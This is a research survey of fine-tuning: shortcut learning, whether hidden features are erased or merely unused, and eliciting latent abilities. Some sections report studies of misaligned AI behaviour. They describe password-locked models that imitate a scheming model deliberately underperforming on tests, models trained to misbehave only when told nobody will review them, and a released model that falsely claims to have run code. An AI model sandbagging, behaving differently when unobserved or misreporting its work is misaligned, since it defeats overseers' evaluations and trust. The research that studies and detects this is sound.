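Larger models still learn shortcuts. Shin and colleagues fine-tuned seven video models with up to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and each model's text-only accuracy rose by at least 20 points. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) tested reward models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters that judge answers about images. The larger ones were more accurate overall, but models of every size did badly on some datasets unlike their training data because they relied on one type of input, such as the text.

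Scale seems to change which features are easy. In the experiments on feature strength, the rankings for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B had a correlation of 0.82, so they were similar but not identical. All the safety-related features became stronger in a 27-billion-parameter model, especially harmful advice. Together with the RoBERTa results, this suggests that abstract features are easier for larger models with more pre-training to use. Models can still rely on a simple feature instead when it is much easier to use and the data contain few counterexamples.

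The evidence for commercial models is mostly about behaviour. Murray and colleagues built an automated search for prompts that trigger the wrong kind of response, and ran it on Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.1, all of which have newer successors. Asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Given a list of everyday suggestions, such as going for a walk if it's sunny, GPT-5.1 wrote Python code, apparently because of the repeated "if". The search looks for failures, so it can't show how common they are. Outsiders also can't see these models' training data, so they can't confirm that a correlation in the data was the cause.

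Murray and colleagues could test the cause in Tülu 3. Its training data include about 250 questions of the form "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", with answers that reject the premise. The model learned to reject true premises too, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When they trained versions with fewer of these examples, or with added examples that confirm true inventions, the models rejected true premises less often. The original model had used the form of the question as a shortcut instead of relying on whether the premise was true.

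*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) finds that language models associate sentence structures with particular subjects. It calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because, again, nobody outside the companies knows whether those models trained on the relevant dataset. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) extends the idea to the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow fine-tuning, using an openly available coding model with 32 billion parameters.

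The original rule has direct support only in models the size of BERT and GPT-2. Experiments on open models with up to 32 billion parameters show that features still compete, but they did not use the same measure of difficulty. No published experiment seems to have measured the extractability of two competing features in a frontier model, fine-tuned the model on labels that fit both, and checked which one it used.

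## Is a hidden feature erased or only unused?

If a fine-tuned model follows a shortcut, the target feature can be in one of three states. It is unused if the network still computes it but the output layer gives it too little weight. It is weakened if training has suppressed or distorted it inside the network. It is missing if the network never built it. The model may make the same mistakes in all three cases, so we can't tell them apart by its error rate. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) notes that a language model trained to forget particular information can fail every multiple-choice question on a subject while a decoder trained on its activations still recovers the answers.

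Researchers mainly use two tests to tell whether a hidden feature is erased or only unused. In one, they freeze the network and train a new output layer on balanced data, in which the shortcut no longer predicts the label. In the other, they retrain the whole model on the lost ability and check whether it learns faster than a model that never had it.

| State of the feature | New output layer on balanced data | Retraining the whole model |
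|---|---|---|
| Unused | nearly as accurate as a network trained without the shortcut | very fast |
| Weakened | recovers part of that accuracy | slower, but still faster than for a model that never had the feature |
| Missing | little better than with random weights below it | no faster than for a model that never had the feature |

A new output layer is a linear probe, so it can miss features that are encoded nonlinearly. Researchers also need to measure a feature before fine-tuning, so they can tell whether fine-tuning weakened it or the network had only partly learned it in the first place.

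### Replacing the output layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied the output-layer test to Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds, like the one Hermann and colleagues used. Bird and background disagree in only 240 of the 4,795 training pictures, so the background is a good shortcut. The procedure is short:

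1. Fine-tune a pre-trained ResNet-50 on the ordinary, unbalanced data.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze everything below it.
3. Take a small set of labelled pictures with equal numbers of each combination of bird and background.
4. Train a new output layer on this set, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.

They did the last step ten times, each with a different balanced subset, and averaged the weights. They used the same method on three other datasets, two of them with BERT. The "worst group" is the combination of label and shortcut on which the model is least accurate.

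| Dataset | Shortcut | Worst group, before → after | Average, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour of celebrities | gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MNLI (BERT) | negation words | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (BERT) | mentions of groups such as a religion | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

The new output layer can only reweight what the frozen network already computes, so on Waterbirds the network had encoded the birds well and its old output layer had relied too much on the background. The gain on MNLI was smaller, and a method that trains the whole network, giving extra weight to the groups it does badly on, reached 77.7%, three points more than the new output layer. BERT's activations may have lacked a little of the information the task needed, though the two methods also use the data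 differently.

Kirichenko and colleagues checked the result by removing the shortcut, replacing the backgrounds behind the birds in the test pictures with plain grey. A network whose training pictures all had matching backgrounds scored 94% on the grey pictures, compared with 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures. A network trained only on grey backgrounds scored 95.5%.

The network might have kept its bird features from pre-training on ImageNet. To test whether a network can also learn a feature while a shortcut competes with it, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on two-part pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half. When this digit matched every label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new output layer could still classify the bottom half accurately when it showed another digit or an item of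 clothing, but it was less accurate for cars and trucks, which were the hardest. When the digit matched only 99% of the labels, a new output layer could classify even the vehicles almost as accurately as it could with a network trained without the digit. Counterexamples in 1% of the training data can therefore be enough for a network to learn the harder feature, even if it still relies too much on the easier one.

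### How a random output layer distorts good features

Fine-tuning can also damage a good pre-trained feature. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces this to the new output layer, which normally starts with random weights.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is their sum. The pre-trained network computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the output layer multiplies it by *v*, so the model would be right on every input if v = 1. But x₂ is always zero in the fine-tuning data.

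1. The output weight *v* starts at a random value, so the outputs are wrong even though the feature is right.
2. Gradient descent reduces the error by changing *v* and b₁ together, because both affect the output. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays constant.
3. The other weight, b₂, never changes, because its input is always zero.
4. Training stops when v × b₁ = 1. The model then fits all the training data, but b₁ and b₂ are no longer equal.

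| Starting *v* | Final *v* | Final b₁ | What the model computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | x₁ + 0.79x₂ |
| 2 | 1.82 | 0.55 | x₁ + 1.82x₂ |
| −2 | −1.82 | −0.55 | x₁ − 1.82x₂ |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | x₁ + x₂ |

In the first three rows, fine-tuning damages the feature itself, so replacing the output layer afterwards would not repair the model. No single *v* can make both v × b₁ and v × b₂ equal to 1. The last row shows why it helps to train the output layer first, with everything else frozen. This brings *v* to 1, which leaves no error for full fine-tuning to correct by changing b₁.

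Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for two-layer linear networks. Even with perfect pre-trained features, fine-tuning from a random output layer leaves errors on unfamiliar inputs throughout training, so stopping early doesn't avoid them. These errors don't occur if the output layer is correct from the start. Kumar and colleagues then compare the methods on image recognition, using six training datasets and ten test sets that differ from them.

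| Method | Images like the training data | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune everything | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Train only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the output layer first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The gap was largest for models trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. Full fine-tuning scored 55.5%, compared with 79.7% for training only the output layer.

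Measurements of the activations loosely fit the theory. On a set of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the activations by an average of 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is much smaller than in the two-number example, where the weight on the unfamiliar input doesn't move at all. Training the output layer first had a clearer effect, reducing both changes to about a seventeenth of those values.

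Full fine-tuning still beat training only the output layer when the test images closely resembled the training images, and it could also do so when the pre-trained features were poorer. The experiments tested changes in style, place or subtype, and none was built around a shortcut, so fine-tuning can weaken a good feature even without a competing one.

### Accuracy that a constant brings back

In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) mostly kept the pre-trained output layer instead of starting with a random one, and the features were much better preserved. They took a ResNet-50 that could recognise 1,000 classes of photographs, fine-tuned it on half the classes in a new style, such as sketches, and tested it on all the classes in that style. Accuracy rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the fine-tuned classes and fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the classes left out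 of fine-tuning.

This looks like severe forgetting. To locate the damage, Mai and colleagues split the probability that the model gives to an absent class *c* into two factors:

p(c) = p(any absent class) × p(c, given that the class is absent from fine-tuning)

Only the total probability that the model gave to the absent classes had collapsed. The model could still tell those classes apart, but it scored all of them too low compared with the fine-tuned classes. Adding the same constant to every absent class's score therefore restored much of the accuracy. Two ways of choosing the constant, neither of which needed examples of the absent classes, raised accuracy on those classes to 30.5% and 54.0%. Accuracy on the fine-tuned classes was 80.3% with the first method but dropped to 60.1% with the second.

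Fine-tuning even improved the features for classes absent from the fine-tuning data. Mai and colleagues ignored the output layer and assigned each picture to the class with the nearest average activations. On the absent classes, this method scored 32.5% before fine-tuning and 50.5% after. The network had adapted to the new style, which helped with classes it hadn't seen in that style. The output weights for the absent classes also kept their relationships to one another, because without examples of their own they all moved in nearly the same direction.

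On Office-Home, another set of images in several styles, the recovery was less complete. Accuracy on absent classes fell from 65.5% to 22.4%, and the two constants raised it to 44.9% and 63.1%, respectively. The finding also depends on the optimizer. It held over a thousandfold range of learning rates with ordinary gradient descent. With Adam, the usual kind of optimizer for language models, it held at a hundredth of the default learning rate but failed badly at the default.

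### Wrappers around an old ability

It is harder to tell what a language model has kept after fine-tuning, because nobody has a full list of what it could do beforehand. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, avoided this problem by using small Transformers with known abilities. They compiled some directly from a program and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar.

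In the main experiment, a model learned during pre-training to count letters in a string. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about the letter *a*. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the model could count *a* and add one. Models that had rarely counted *b* in pre-training used this shortcut and did well only on strings with the same pattern. Models with more practice at *b* learned to count it properly, as long as some fine-tuning strings broke the pattern.

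Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper, a small transformation on top of an ability that is otherwise intact. They found it by looking for the neurons whose removal most improved performance on the original task. Removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*s, and its accuracy on the new task fell correspondingly. The number of *a*s could also still be recovered from the activations with linear probes, with much the same pattern across layers as before fine-tuning.

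The researchers then retrained the models to count *a*. After 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, a model that had practised *b* well in pre-training recovered the old ability in 100 to 1,000 steps. A model that had learned the wrapper took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* but not *a* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. So recovering the wrapped ability was faster than learning it from scratch, but it saved only about a third of the steps.

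Jain and colleagues found a similar result when they fine-tuned small language models that write simple stories to stop using plot twists. With one method, the share of stories with a twist fell to 12%, the same as for a model that had never seen twists in training. After 30 steps of retraining, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the model that had never seen twists. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%. Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on very few stories.

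The wrapper finding held best when the learning rate was a hundredth of the pre-training rate. When it was a tenth, probes recovered the number of *a*s less accurately from models that had rarely been trained to count *b*s, so the old ability had weakened. In the compiled models, the higher rate changed which letters the model attended to only if the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut.

In the wrapper case, the ability that the shortcut was built on survived. The target was counting *b*, and a model that had almost never done this before fine-tuning may have had no *b*-counting feature for the shortcut to hide. The experiment is strong evidence that old abilities persist, but it doesn't show that a target feature persists when a shortcut masks it.

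### Behaviour changes before the features do

A later experiment helps explain why the learning rate matters. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small Transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol has several interchangeable expansions, like synonyms. They then fine-tuned the models on text that used only half of these expansions.

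The models soon stopped producing the deleted expansions, whose share fell from about 50% to nearly zero. But they could still process them as input. When Luo and colleagues replaced an expansion in the context with a deleted synonym, the activations hardly changed, and the models still predicted what came next almost as well as possible. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more training.

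Lowering the learning rate η slows the loss of features more than it slows the change in behaviour. The training data push the model's behaviour consistently in one direction, so *t* steps move it a distance proportional to η × t, and the number of steps needed is proportional to 1/η. Luo and colleagues attribute the later loss of features to random noise in the updates. Random steps partly cancel, so they cover a distance proportional only to η × √t, and the number needed is proportional to 1/η². At a tenth of the learning rate, the behaviour takes ten times as many steps to change, and the features take a hundred times as many to erode. Fine-tuning at a low rate is therefore much more likely to end while the ability is hidden but not yet erased.

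Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, made the loss happen sooner. A penalty for moving away from the pre-trained weights delayed or prevented it. Luo and colleagues saw a similar sequence in a model pre-trained on two languages and fine-tuned on one.

An ability can even return without retraining on it. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a Transformer facts about two groups of invented people, A and B. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those of group B. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and later slowly declined.

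They explain this with a simple memory model. Questions about different people share much of their structure, so an update for a new fact also moves the activations for every old one. If *h* is the activation vector for an old fact, α measures how much structure the questions share, and δ is the average error signal from the new facts, then early in fine-tuning

dh/dτ ≈ −αδ

All the old facts therefore shift together towards the new answers. The differences between them survive, but the model can't read out the facts about group A. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the common shift interferes with the new facts too, and the network's normalization layers allow training to reverse the shift. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and cause the lasting loss.

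When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the Transformer's activations, the collapse disappeared. In a pre-trained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored the old facts. The repair resembles Mai and colleagues' constant, but it acts inside the network. So a feature can remain in the network even when a simple shift in earlier layers makes it inaccessible to the output layer.

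Other measurements suggest more internal change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on MNLI and three other tasks. Activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Chopra then split the activations into many sparse features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that had learned its features from the original model. In a late layer, the similarity of these features was only 0.557 for MNLI.

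This result is a good reason not to treat high overall similarity as proof that every feature is intact, but it doesn't measure how much was erased. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, which may be enough to switch many sparse features on or off. The autoencoder may also fit the changed activations poorly.

### Which kinds of training cause real loss

The best evidence for weakened or missing features comes from networks trained from scratch, such as those in which Hermann and Lampinen found shape suppressed. A standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet shows a similar limit. When shape and texture conflict, it follows shape in 21.4% of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only its output layer, using images without their original texture, and the figure rose to 34.0%. Training the whole network from scratch on such images gives 81.4%. Most of the preference for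 texture therefore lies below the output layer, and retraining that layer can't remove it.

Pre-training has usually built the harder feature before the shortcut competes with it in fine-tuning. With a low learning rate and an output layer that already suits the task, fine-tuning will probably leave the feature intact but unused. A randomly initialized output layer, a high learning rate, strong weight decay or very long training makes it more likely that the feature is weakened. If pre-training never built the feature and the shortcut fits every label, fine-tuning may not build it either.

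Training on one task after another seems to erase some features and leave others intact but unused. In *Lost or Hidden?* (2026), new probes on image networks recovered much of the accuracy on an earlier task. The recovery was incomplete for every training method but one, so part of the information was probably gone or no longer linearly readable.

Reinforcement learning may do less damage than supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compares the two on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model trained to answer science questions. Supervised fine-tuning taught the task faster but disrupted more of the model's circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. The comparison covers only one model and one task, and reinforcement learning's slower pace may explain some of the difference.

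The evidence on masking in language models is somewhat indirect, because the studies by Luo, Palit, Jain and their respective colleagues mostly tracked abilities that the fine-tuning data no longer required. A masked target still predicts the labels, so it might survive better, since training strengthens it slightly until the shortcut has removed the error. But in Hermann and Lampinen's images, shape was suppressed even though it predicted every label. The BERT results on MNLI are closer to masking in language models. They suggest that the model had kept much of what it needed to ignore negation words, but they don't settle whether the same is true of word overlap.

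## When does fine-tuning bring out an ability the model already has?

If fine-tuning often leaves an unused feature intact, a little more training on the right data should make the model use it. Researchers call this elicitation, meaning that the model shows an ability it already has rather than learning a new one. Elicitation can take as little as one training example, or changes to a dozen of a model's billions of parameters, which is much easier than the experiments on shortcuts would suggest.

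### Unlocking a hidden ability

The cleanest test starts with a model that certainly has an ability but doesn't show it. Researchers know of few natural examples, so Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made their own for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). A password-locked model does a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly if it doesn't. They built each one in three steps:

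1. Fine-tune a capable model to do the task as well as it can.
2. Fine-tune a much weaker model to imitate it, which gives genuine but mostly poor answers.
3. Train a fresh copy of the capable model to give the strong answers when the prompt contains the password and the weak answers when it doesn't.

They then fine-tuned the locked model without using the password. Its score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover.

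On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than 4. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

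The unlocking also extended well beyond the demonstrations. Training on one branch of maths or one level of difficulty fully unlocked the rest. When the researchers locked a model on both code and maths, training on one usually unlocked the other too. This worked even when each subject had its own password, though those locks were weaker to begin with. Examples from a single subject fit both "answer correctly" and "answer correctly in this subject", and the models mostly learned the broader rule.

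In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) also trained models to reveal an ability only when given a password, and compared ways to bring it out. Fine-tuning worked best. Showing the model a few examples in the prompt, or writing the start of its answer for it, worked moderately well. Activation steering, which directly changes the model's activations, did not work well.

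### Where unlocking failed

Fine-tuning did not always recover the full ability, mostly because of the training data. In one of Greenblatt and colleagues' tasks, the model had to explain what was wrong with a piece of code. It scored much lower after training on reference explanations than it did with the password, no matter how many explanations were used, probably because it couldn't imitate them closely. When the strong model wrote the demonstrations, the locked model got very close to its full score on every task.

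Mediocre demonstrations had a similar effect. Models trained on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, did better than Llama-7B but often far worse than they could with the password. Adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Training on a subject that wasn't used in the locking wasn't very effective either.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock models without using good demonstrations, relying only on a check of whether each answer was correct. In one method, the model answered 640 problems, and they fine-tuned it on the 64 best answers, then repeated the process. This recovered most of the ability on code and on the explanations. It did much worse on maths, because the locked model was imitating a model that could solve hardly any of the problems, which left few correct answers to train on. A model locked into producing random text never improved.

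### How realistic is a password lock?

Roger and Greenblatt explain in a post about the work that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, might deliberately underperform on tests. A password lock imitates this underperformance, but it may be too easy to break.

The lock might be only a thin layer of fine-tuning on top of an ability that pre-training built, like the wrappers Jain and colleagues found. Greenblatt and colleagues checked this with small Transformers that applied a series of simple functions to four numbers. They trained some of the models normally and then locked them, and trained others with the lock from the first step. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock, but the total was still small.

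As a check, the researchers also fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak model they were already imitating. Correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Those answers could hardly have taught the models to do better, so the locks may have been fragile, and some of the unlocking may come just from disturbing them.

Greenblatt and colleagues point out other ways the locked ability differs from a naturally hidden one. The lock follows a simple rule, whereas a real model's ability might be hidden in ways that depend on the context. They also deliberately trained the model to give strong answers, so the ability may have been unusually easy to bring out. And the locked model's weak answers were poor imitations of good ones, which gave reinforcement learning a starting point.

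The standard for having an ability also differs between studies. For Greenblatt and colleagues, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt would make it perform well. BERT's semantic roles don't meet this standard, although a probe can read them. Fine-tuning only has to make a locked model do something it already does in other circumstances.

### Training thirteen numbers

The number of parameters that training has to change is another clue to whether it is eliciting an ability or teaching one. A usual way to train fewer parameters is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, called an adapter. Even the smallest standard adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further with a method they call TinyLoRA. It changes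 a weight matrix *W* to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the main directions in which *W* acts and how strongly it acts in each. The *P*s are fixed random matrices. Training changes only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many weight matrices can share. The update therefore recombines directions that the model already uses.

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded a correct final answer, with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions.

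| Parameters trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

An update of thirteen 16-bit parameters takes up 208 bits, about as much as 26 letters of plain text. An update that small probably couldn't contain a method for solving word problems, so the method was presumably in the model already.

The size of the gain is less certain. In a second experiment with a different set-up, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before fine-tuning, and training 13 parameters raised this only to 91.8%. Part of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from prompting or the format of the answers. Harder problems give better evidence. Across six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained parameters and to 53.2% with 196, compared with 55.2% when all 7.6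 billion were trained. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pre-training, in which case fine-tuning would still be eliciting what the model had learned, but some of that would be remembered material.

The table also shows that the number of parameters needed depends on the training method as well as the model. To reach the same performance, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as those reinforcement learning needed. Morris and colleagues think this is because a written solution contains wording and other details that don't affect the answer, and the model has to learn to reproduce those too. A reward carries very little information, but all of it concerns whether the answer is right. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the gap might be smaller if the model trained on solutions in its own words.

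Supervised training can achieve most of the gains of full fine-tuning by changing only a small number of parameters. In an earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and different co-authors trained randomly chosen parameters and measured how much of the performance gap between the pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one this closed. Training between 10 and 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. Across model families and kinds of task, the relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed fitted a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off.

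### Counting the bits

Accuracy can't distinguish elicitation from teaching, because a model may start with the same poor score in both cases and finish with the same good one. What should differ is how much the model has to take from the training data in between. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure this. It builds on the online code in which Alice sends labels to Bob, but here they both start with the pre-trained model and keep training it as the labels arrive. The excess description length (EDL) is

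EDL = MDL − n × L_test

The MDL is again the total number of bits that Alice sends, here for *n* training labels. L_test is the average number of bits needed to encode a new label from the same source using the finished model. Subtracting n × L_test from the MDL removes the bits that *n* labels would still need after training. The remainder is the information about the task that the model learned from the data.

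Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and the model starts by guessing, at 1 bit per label. These numbers are invented:

| | Elicitation | Teaching | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost during training | 1 bit for the first 10 labels, then 0.1 | falls gradually, averaging 0.6 bits | 1 bit throughout |
| MDL | 109 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Finished model's cost for 1,000 new labels | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
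| EDL | 9 | 500 | 0 |

The first two models have equal starting losses and equal final losses, but one absorbs 9 bits and the other 500. Random labels have the highest MDL, although they contain nothing to learn, and their EDL is correctly zero.

Donoway and colleagues use simple models to show what might produce each pattern. In the elicitation case, a learner can already follow eight rules but has not identified which one the task requires. If the rules all give different answers to the first question, encoding the correct answer takes 3 bits, and seeing it rules out the other seven rules. The learner then needs no more data, so EDL stays at 3 bits however many examples follow, and EDL per example keeps falling.

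Suppose a learner is being taught a task made up of 100 separate concepts, and it can't generalise until it has seen an example of each. If each example shows a random concept, this takes about 519 examples on average. Suppose also that each label takes 1 bit to encode until then and none afterwards. After 400 examples, the labels have taken 400 bits, and 400 new labels would take just as many, so EDL is zero. Once the learner has seen every concept, EDL jumps to about 519 bits and stays there, so EDL per example rises before it falls.

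### What is proved and what is measured

The main theorem is that EDL is never negative on average, provided that no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data. Each training label is new to the model when Alice sends it, so the label's expected code length equals the model's loss on new data at that moment. The expected EDL is therefore the sum, over all the examples, of how much higher that loss was than the loss at the end of training. Under the theorem's condition, none of these differences can be negative. Donoway and colleagues also prove that, if training approaches the lowest achievable loss as the data grow, EDL per example approaches an older measure, surplus description length per example. Calculating the older measure requires knowing that lowest loss, which researchers usually don't.

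The claim that elicitation takes few bits depends on the simple models and on experiments, since none of the above proves it. In *Bits That Count* (2026), Donoway and colleagues found that a few bits, often from a single example, could elicit a large part of a model's best performance, while teaching needed orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level. Their most convincing experiment changed what the model knew beforehand, which makes it much stronger evidence than a comparison of unrelated tasks. After they taught a model multiplication in one notation, a later task that had shown the teaching pattern switched to the elicitation pattern, and the information needed fell by a factor of 10 to 100.

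They also report how much information an adapter can absorb before it does worse than full fine-tuning. The limit was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained parameter for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. They don't yet have a theory that explains these limits.

EDL depends on the optimizer and learning rate, so comparisons need to keep these fixed. A model may also learn the required answer format in the first few examples, which looks like elicitation even if the model then learns the task slowly. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the bits for the answer itself.

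A harder problem is that EDL measures how much the model's predictions improve, not what they are based on. If a training set contains a very easy shortcut, the model will learn it from a few examples and then do well at predicting new labels from the same source. The EDL will be low, just as if training had elicited the intended ability. For Shin and colleagues' video models, measuring EDL wouldn't have shown how much of the improvement came from the wording of the questions.

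### Finding a tendency without its trigger

The same reasoning suggests a way to look for unwanted behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. If a model already has the behaviour, it should need less training to show it everywhere. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, fine-tuned models on obvious examples of a behaviour while allowing only a random fraction of the trainable parameters to change. For each fraction *p*, they calculated

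R(p) = score after training fraction p / score after training all of them

A language model assigns the score by rating how strongly the answers show the behaviour. An R of 1 means the limited training worked as well as the unlimited training.

One experiment used five models trained to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One left out obvious dangers, for example, and another went along with bad reasoning. Each had a control model that always behaved well. Ten existing attacks, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, drew out the bad behaviour equally often from the misbehaving models and their controls. Fine-tuning only some of the parameters distinguished the two, usually most clearly when 3% to 10% could change. With too few, neither model learned anything, and with too many, both learned the behaviour.

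The results on ordinary released models are more interesting because nobody put those behaviours in for the experiment. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express something like emotional distress after several turns of conversation. Kane and colleagues trained it on distressed answers and, for comparison, on answers in Greek and answers full of references to birds. For distress, training 5% of the adapter's parameters worked about as well as training all of them. The other two behaviours needed at least 25%. In a separate comparison with two models that don't show distress, Gemma needed 15% to 25%, and at those levels the other models still fell short of their own results with full training.

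Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. An earlier large search had found prompts that trigger these false claims, but none that make the model angrily attack the user or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

These comparisons support each other because they have different weaknesses. Comparing different behaviours can mislead, since answering in Greek may simply require a bigger change than sounding upset, whether or not the model has a hidden tendency. Comparing different models on the same behaviour avoids that problem, but the models also differ in other ways. The experiments with matched controls avoid both problems, but only for behaviours that the researchers had trained into the models. In all of these cases, the models could probably produce the behaviour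 if asked, so the method detects how readily they do it.

Kane and colleagues don't claim to have a reliable audit. They don't know how often the method would miss a behaviour or raise a false alarm, and an auditor needs to suspect a behaviour to write examples of it. But in tests on seven models built by other researchers, examples of a merely related behaviour were enough to distinguish each model from the original.

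### Learning from a labeller that makes mistakes

The training data discussed so far have mostly been correct. If a model is more capable than whoever labels its data, some of the labels will be wrong, and training could either bring out the model's ability or teach it the labeller's mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by using small models to label data for large ones. They were interested in a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

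They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a large model on the results. They also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak labeller) / (large model with correct labels − weak labeller)

If the weak labeller is right 60% of the time, the large model reaches 90% accuracy when trained on correct labels, and the student trained on weak labels reaches 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A student that only matches its labeller has a PGR of 0.

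The students consistently outperformed their labellers. On 22 language datasets, including ethics, common sense and natural language inference, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. Adding a loss term that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The results were much worse for reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two chatbot answers people prefer. None of the improved methods worked in every setting.

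These results fit the idea that the labels only had to bring out an ability the large model already had, but they don't fully establish it. A model can also do better than its labels when their mistakes follow no pattern it can learn. The upper score comes from fine-tuning on correct labels, so the gap may also include abilities the model learned from that training.

Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models probably outdid Llama-7B because its particular errors were hard for them to imitate.

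### Truth and the labeller's opinion

When training labels come from a fallible labeller, a model could learn to predict either what is true or what the labeller would say. Only the second fits every label, because the labels include the labeller's mistakes. Those mistakes push the model away from the target feature, what is true, whereas the counterexamples in the earlier shortcut experiments pushed the model towards its target feature.

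The student may learn the true rule despite the labeller's mistakes, because those mistakes may be hard to predict. Marty and colleagues' compression account gives a rough idea of how many labels it takes before the student does better by imitating them. As an invented example, suppose the labeller is right 80% of the time, so correcting the labels that the true rule gets wrong takes about 0.72 bits per label. Suppose also that a rule that reproduces the mistakes takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the true one. The true rule then gives the shorter message up to about 14,000 labels, and after that the rule that reproduces the mistakes does. If the mistakes follow a simple pattern that takes only 1,000 extra bits to describe, the change comes at about 1,400 labels. More labels from the same source therefore won't necessarily help the student learn the true rule.

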